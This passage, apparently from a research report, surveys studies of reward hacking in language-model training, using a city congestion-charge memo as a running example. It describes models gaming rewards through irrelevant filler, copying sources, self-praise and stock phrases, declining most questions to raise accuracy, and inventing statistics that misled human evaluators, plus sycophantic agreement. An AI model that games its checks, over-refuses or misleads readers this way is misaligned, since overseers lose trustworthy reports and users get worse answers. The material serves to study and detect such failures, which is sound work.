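Amatya and colleagues trained the same starting model separately with five published methods for making models more factual, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. None of the methods produced a substantial gain over the starting model on a common set of tests. About two-fifths of the long answers contained claims that were true but irrelevant. When the team removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests.

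One request was for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. A model trained without the relevance reward wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. Its answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward.

The untrained model produced filler too, so this isn't good evidence that the training caused it. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 7 points, compared with 4 points for the version trained with the full reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The amount of filler is also uncertain. When Amatya's team checked a sample of the claims the automatic filter labeled irrelevant, they confirmed that only 55% were.

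The study also does not refute the original 23-point gain in precision from the combined reward, because Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Amatya and colleagues have stronger evidence against two other methods. One, KnowRL, appeared to raise accuracy on a set of short factual questions. They tested the version its developers released and found the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the measure covered only the questions the model answered, and the share it declined to answer rose from 10% to 93%. Out of 500 questions, the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

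The other method, FAITH, trains on questions with short answers. After the team retrained the model, its biographies averaged three words. They had the highest precision in the comparison, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each.

### When copying earns the reward

Another common reward is faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the given sources support. It suits systems that search for documents and write from them, as a model would when preparing the congestion memo. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that the easiest way to earn this reward is to copy from the sources.

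A source almost always supports a sentence copied from it. On one set of questions, a checker rejected sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied. Pham and colleagues trained this model on the faithfulness reward, then tried two common safeguards: a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Faithfulness | Share of words copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Match with known answers |
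|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, the model's answers became almost perfectly faithful, but they shrank to about a sentence and matched the known answers much less often. The penalty for drifting stopped the extra copying, but the model declined more questions. The penalty for copying made it decline most questions, and two-thirds of the sentences it did write were empty, like "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

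Pham and colleagues' own solution gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the sources support. It also changes GRPO, which ordinarily gives every sentence in a draft the same advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. The new method compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of drafts.

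Across four models and five sets of questions, training cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers from before and after training. They preferred the new answer in 22 pairs and the old one in 12, and had no preference in the rest. However, a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing, and the trained models declined fewer questions even when the sources held no answer.

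Copying would be especially harmful in a policy memo. A sentence that explains why the MTA's traffic figures differ from the Vital City analyst's appears in neither source, so a checker is more likely to reject it than a sentence copied from either one.

### What a list of claims leaves out

A checker can only judge what a text states, so it can't detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Its facts are correct, but it says she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines the facts that remain after AI agents discuss a news article, warns that these facts can mislead if the agents drop caveats or counterevidence. A memo could likewise report the revenue from New York's charge accurately but leave out the lawsuit that might have ended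 the charge.

Researchers can catch some omissions by listing the facts that an answer should include. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question eight times, then listed the important claims that Wikipedia supported. Training rewarded answers for covering this list as well as for being accurate. They report a better balance of precision and recall than with rewards based on FActScore, which made answers more accurate but less complete. But the list contains only facts from the original model's answers, so it wouldn't help with a lawsuit that none of them mentioned.

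Factual precision also weights every claim equally, so the date of a public meeting counts as much as the revenue forecast. Like a rubric total, it doesn't measure how much emphasis the memo gives each point.

Weak reasoning is harder to detect than a false statement. Suppose a memo contains these four sentences:

- New York charges most cars $9 to enter part of Manhattan.
- The charge raised over $550 million in its first year.
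- Our city has about a tenth as many people as New York.
- A $9 charge here would therefore raise about $55 million a year.

The first three could all be true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Revenue depends on how many cars enter the charging zone, which may have little to do with the city's population. If the checker finds no evidence about the forecast, it marks the forecast as unsupported, just as it would a careful one. If the checker drops the forecast as uncheckable, the memo has a precision of 100%.

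Newer checkers can find some faulty inferences. Huang and colleagues' system uses the whole report as context, searches for several documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. On their own test, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older checker that splits text into claims. The errors they planted included reversed cause and effect and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. These are still faults in particular sentences, but a memo's recommendation depends on the whole argument and on value judgements that no document could confirm.

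### The case for a minimum standard

These weaknesses matter less when a fact check only screens out unacceptable drafts and another score ranks the ones that pass. A memo that cites an invented study would fail whatever its rubric score, and the fact check would give no extra credit for adding ten more true sentences to a passing memo. A rubric or judge also needs a fact check alongside it, because training on rubrics can increase the number of incorrect claims in a model's answers.

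*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a pass-or-fail check can work in training. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a model found no contradiction between the answer and documents from a web search, and 0 otherwise. In Qwen3-8B's long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

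They also trained the model on VeriScore, which gives partial credit. That reduced the share of incorrect claims to 51.7%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended conversation, fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% under the pass-or-fail reward. The smaller drop was partly due to a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour and a rule that stopped training if any general skill declined by more than 10%.

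Checking for contradictions helps with analytical writing because a forecast that no document discusses can pass, whereas VeriScore would count it against the memo if it extracted it. But an invented detail that no document discusses can also pass, and so can an almost empty answer, so the test needs a second score that rewards useful content. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' results also support using both kinds of score. Training on precision and relevance together produced answers that were more accurate than the untrained model's and won more comparisons.

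Fact checks are most dependable when the evidence is a defined set of records. The review of formal methods describes VeriFin, a system that uses a logic program to test financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. A city could use a similar check on the revenue and traffic figures in a memo if the agency published its accounts.

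Under a strict standard, where one rejected claim fails the whole document, a long document can fail even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another. A memo with 100 claims, all true, would then pass only 0.98^100, or 13%, of the time. In training, this would push the model towards shorter memos with safer claims. Failing a memo only for a clear contradiction or an invented source would reduce the problem, and a person could review the claims that the checker could not confirm.

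## What do inflated scores look like?

Score inflation is the part of a gain in score that an independent assessment does not confirm. The writing may improve by less than the score suggests or, in severe cases, get worse while the score keeps rising. Models trained on rubrics have written longer answers that cover more of the rubric's points, but judges who don't see the rubric have rated those answers as less accurate, less relevant and worse overall. The evidence that training also makes models better at misleading people is weaker, because the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

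### Summaries that people liked less

In an early demonstration at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training used a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of summaries. People preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

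Part of this success came from a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point:

reward = reward model's score − penalty weight × log(summary's probability under the trained model / its probability under the original model)

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of further training by training several models against an earlier reward model, each with a different penalty weight. People then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light training produced summaries that people liked more. With heavier training, people's approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower approval.

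One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overtrained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of another post, about a worker who watched Netflix all day, had the same misspelled "postponees", triple question mark and closing plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the gist, but anyone who read two or three of them would have noticed the problem.

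The reward models also had a subtler bias toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the main reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

A score can also stop working as the writing gets better. ROUGE, the word-matching score, matched people's judgments in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models. On summaries from the model trained on human preferences, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. So testing a score on older drafts may not show how well it works on newer ones.

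### How the gap grows

Asking people to rate drafts at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, then raised the proxy scores using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which has a model write n drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

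The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the results have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how much optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades.

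For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β, where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 4 congestion memos by proxy score would then raise the gold score by 0.64, and picking the best of 147 would raise it by 1.00. Picking the best of 22,000 would raise it by only 0.75, so the extra search would produce a worse memo. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula. They chose it using up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

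Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then:

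expected gain in gold score = gain in proxy score × variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained reflects real improvement. The score is inflated, but raising it still improves the writing. A falling gold score therefore suggests something worse than ordinary noise, such as a proxy that consistently overrates a certain kind of text.

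The same pattern appears in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, and found that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines theoretically how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. The gold scores in both sets of experiments came from models, so Stiennon and colleagues' results are important evidence that human approval can rise and then fall in the same way.

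### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

A rubric's criteria are explicit, which might make it harder to exploit than a reward model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for two separate faults: a judge that credits criteria the answer doesn't meet, and a rubric that omits something important.

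They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one version using verdicts from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another using verdicts from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

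Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credited criteria worth 20 points across a batch of congestion memos, and the whole panel rejected 13 of those points, the rate would be 65%.

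| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine with the weak judge, the rate rose by a similar amount for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

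The rate can rise even if the model isn't learning to fool the judge. When a model stops improving, genuine new credits become rare, but random changes in the judge's verdicts continue and make up more of the total. However, other measures suggest that the answers got worse late in training. The weak judge's medical scores rose almost to the end, while the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

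HealthBench, which has its own questions and rubrics, showed the same pattern. The weak-judge model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The strong-judge model reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Both rubric-based measures, the panel's score and HealthBench, indicate that training with the weak judge improved the answers at first, but that the later gains in the weak judge's score were misleading.

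In a separate test, the strong judge matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the panel's members did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the strong-judge runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. The examples below apply their categories to the congestion memo:

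| Judge's mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the memo contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | A revenue forecast and a range | A forecast without a range |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | A statement that the charge would take a larger share of poorer drivers' income | A remark that fairness matters |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The lawsuit that could end the charge | A general comment about legal risk |

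The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A better judge makes fewer mistakes of each kind but still makes some of every kind.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and calculate it in four steps:

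1. They give the model a question together with its rubric, and the model writes ten answers.
2. They calculate the average log probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers when the rubric is present.
3. They remove the rubric and repeat the calculation on the same answers.
4. They subtract the result with the rubric from the result without it.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes answers that follow it more likely. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

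With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score didn't show that this peak had passed. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Stopping at that point would have saved computing time but made little difference to quality, since the panel's medical score later fell by only 0.02.

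A more serious limitation is that the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it only compares the model's ordinary answers with those it writes when following the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which would have encouraged a developer to continue, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

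Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
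|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify correctness, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

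The fall in factual correctness may not mean that a larger share of the claims were false. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the error rate hardly changed. The judges scored answers by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer with three times as many claims and the same error rate could therefore score lower. The extra errors would still matter to a mayor who has to act on six false statements instead of two.

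The judges' instructions may have widened the gap. Judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible, but judges told to favor thoroughness might have split differently. The overall comparison also involved no human readers.

The damage also varied a lot. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. In both medicine and science, the overall loss with the strong judge was less than half the loss with the weak one. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons of overall quality when the judge didn't see the rubric.

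These experiments used small models and fairly short answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. The general pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar conflict between coverage and quality in every repeated run on clinical consultations. The link between inclusion criteria and worse answers remains a correlation. Researchers could test for causation by training the same model on rubrics that differ only in how they weight inclusion.

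### Planting a bias on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature

The planted biases favoured certain words, a particular format, a blessing or explicit self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with each bias on two collections of tasks learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. The worst damage came from self-praise on health questions. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the planted bias raised it to 47.4.

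The model picked up a shortcut sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The earliest exploitation began at step 68, with blessings on health questions, and the latest at step 478, with self-praise on a set of general instructions. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces whatever good answers have in common. In congestion memos, that common feature could be the paragraph on low-income drivers.

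General benchmarks didn't always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, the version trained on general instructions with a self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the version trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted preferences.

A planted bonus shows how a model responds to a strong bias, but not how biased ordinary judges are. Other researchers have found similar shortcuts that nobody planted. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge gave high rubric scores to answers that asserted their own correctness, and that scores fell when a judge had to quote the text supporting each verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise a judge's score. The new instructions made the system begin every explanation with a stock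 passage full of terms the judge scored highly, which raised the score without adding content.

That judge matched human labels on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 cases. It had looked reliable at first because it matched them on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust it.

### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

So far, a careful reader could have caught most of the faults. It would be more worrying if training on human approval produced errors that careful readers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported exactly that. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

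In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both tasks had known answers, so Wen and colleagues could measure how often people accepted wrong ones. They measured this on the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

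| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

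Approval rose in every case, but the models became hardly any more accurate. After training, they invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In one example, a model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

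A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, strongly challenges the story results. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right.

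Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the decline in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

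The correction covers only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team has defended the restricted information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. It does suggest, more narrowly, that if an answer can't be checked against the evidence, either by the model or when the reward is computed, training can favour arguments that sound right, and hurried readers will accept more errors. A 20-year forecast in a congestion memo can't be checked this way either, but no one has run the experiment on policy memos.

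There is also evidence that people's approval can reward a model for agreeing with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people.

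### Symptoms and tests

When two judges disagree at one stage of training, it may only mean that one is stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount, so it can't explain one judge's scores rising while another's fall. The tests below are therefore most informative on drafts from several stages of training. Wang and colleagues found that monitors that examined each stage separately missed the planted shortcut in three of six runs, while programs that could compare early and late drafts detected it in all six.

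Two of the symptoms come from work described earlier. Fact-check rewards can encourage true but irrelevant filler, and a model reworded papers to get higher scores from an AI reviewer. Most of the tests are proposals based on these studies and would need to be tried on real reports before anyone relied on them.

| Symptom | How it might look | Study | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
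| Strange, repetitive style | Every summary contains the same odd phrases | Stiennon and colleagues | People compare summaries from early and late in training |
| More coverage but worse reading | A report triples in length and buries its answer | Mahmoud and colleagues | Experts choose between old and new reports without seeing the rubric, and a checker counts the false claims in each |
| Credit for half-met criteria | A policy analysis gives a forecast but not the required range | Mahmoud and colleagues | Stronger judges from other companies regrade the newly credited criteria |
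| Self-praise | A memo declares that it has addressed every requirement | Wang and colleagues; *OPD Before RL* | Delete the praise and score the memo again, with a quotation to support each verdict |
| Stock phrases that the judge favours | Every policy analysis opens with the same technical terms | *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* | Remove the opening or replace its terms with plain synonyms, then score the analysis again |
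| True but irrelevant filler | A report on bus funding recounts the history of road tolls | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Remove claims that don't help answer the question and recalculate the score |
| Rewording without new substance | A report's score rises although its evidence hasn't changed | Hatzel and colleagues | A different judge scores both versions, and an expert lists the changes in substance |
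| Agreement with the reader | A policy analysis backs whatever the mayor already favours | *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* | Send the same request from a supporter and an opponent of the charge, then compare the recommendations |
| Convincing but wrong arguments | A summary defends a false conclusion with invented figures | Wen and colleagues | Include questions with known answers, and give evaluators the full sources and enough time to check them |

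## What reduces score inflation, and at what cost?

Several changes to training reduce score inflation, but none has eliminated it. In a study of medical answers, judging related criteria together recovered more than a third of the quality lost by training on summed criteria. Hiding random criteria, checking the judge's verdicts more strictly and rewording vague criteria have produced smaller or less certain gains. Simpler alternatives, such as stopping training earlier, sometimes work better. Most of the evidence comes from model judges.

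The remedies target three faults. Mahmoud and colleagues found the first two, judge errors and missing criteria. Later work suggests a third fault in aggregation, the step of adding up the points, which may let several easy successes offset one serious failure.

### When easy points outweigh a missed decision

The main evidence on aggregation comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 criteria each, and measured two things. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own checklist for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both. The results are averages of three training runs, except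 for the untrained model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Summed, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Summed, with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
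| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on summed criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

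Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, which suggests that length was not the main problem. The penalty for drifting restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by stopping the model from learning much.

To see what the reward depended on, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about as much. A model could therefore score higher by leaving out the key advice and mentioning one more relevant item.

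### Requiring criteria to hold together

ProRubric, the study's own method, has a model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In an urgent medical case, these might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = weight of the groups that hold / weight of all groups

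Each group also has a failure clause that, when it applies, voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For example, a clause might apply when an answer delays urgent care.

The rule changes which congestion memo wins. Under the original sum, Memo B scored 11 out of 15 and Memo D scored 9, although B never told the mayor what to do. Suppose the recommendation and costs form one group, and equity, the comparable city and alternatives form another:

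| Group | Weight | Memo B | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and costs | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Equity, comparable city and alternatives | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Avoids unsupported figures | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | **9** |

B loses its three points for costs because it has no recommendation, so D now has the highest score. But the total score is still the sum of the groups' points. Memos A and C both fall to 2 points, which leaves B well above the average of the four drafts. B's advantage in GRPO is +0.84, compared with +1.15 for D, so training would still make memos like B more likely.

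The result also depends on the grouping. If the recommendation were grouped with alternatives, and costs were grouped with equity and the comparable city, B would win by 9 points to 2.

With grouping, the reward for fixing one fault depends on whether the answer meets the other criteria in the group. If a memo is certain to estimate the costs, raising the chance that it makes a recommendation by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × 7/15, or 0.047, to its expected reward, compared with 0.1 × 4/15, or 0.027, under the original sum. If the memo never estimates the costs, a recommendation adds nothing. This discourages the model from pursuing isolated easy points, but it can also leave a weak model with little to learn from. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, all the answers to a question earned the same reward about two-thirds of the time.

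ProRubric scored 7.7 to 15.5 points higher on appropriateness than summed criteria in all three runs, but remained 17 points below the model before training. With a model twice the size, ProRubric scored 45.8 and summed criteria scored 29.5, while the model scored 62.5 before training.

The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Partial credit for each group gave an appropriateness score of 36.3. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one rating from 1 to 10, without any grouping, did as well as ProRubric. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating worked better than a weighted sum. On science questions, however, one overall rating recovered no more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

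A still simpler method did better on medical answers. The researchers trained another copy to imitate sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. But its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed. In the larger model, imitation also cut accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

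### Why the damage depends on the task

Summed criteria don't always make writing worse. The same researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task and had two judges compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs won by the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
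|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 292 of 300 pairs, and the other judge, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred it in 266. The researchers don't know why writing improved. They suggest the model may have worked extra material into its text instead of tacking it on.

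A congestion memo may resemble the science comparison, which used questions about research literature, more than the writing tasks, which included creative writing. The two judges reached opposite conclusions in the science comparison, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each quality separately, almost none of the trained answers it had preferred passed for avoiding repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently gave more weight to completeness than to focus, while GPT-5.6-luna did the reverse. A busy mayor might agree with GPT-5.6-luna, but the comparison did not include human readers.

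The judges also disagreed about ProRubric's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

### Adding what the rubric left out

Regrouping can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions. The ProRubric researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with summed criteria and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage.

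That is a large gain for one sentence, but the sentence sets nearly the same requirement as the physicians' criteria, so the test was no longer independent of the training. The training judge also applied the new criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's rejections of the untrained model's answers and rated 52% of them as unwarranted.

Failure clauses can also fill gaps in a checklist by naming faults that it doesn't forbid. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. In training, removing most of the clauses reduced appropriateness by 2.3 points. But someone still has to anticipate each fault. For example, a clause could void a memo's causal analysis for ignoring a new rail line, but only if the clause's author knew that the line mattered.

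### Making false credit harder to earn

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the text it is judging. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had each earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In one case, a criterion required the model to ask for a patient's location, and the judge marked it as met even though the model only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

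The MetaRubric method has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. A smaller model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, which tests whether the response contains the necessary facts. Training includes a second version of each request with one important fact changed, so a stock answer that suits both versions is less likely to score well.

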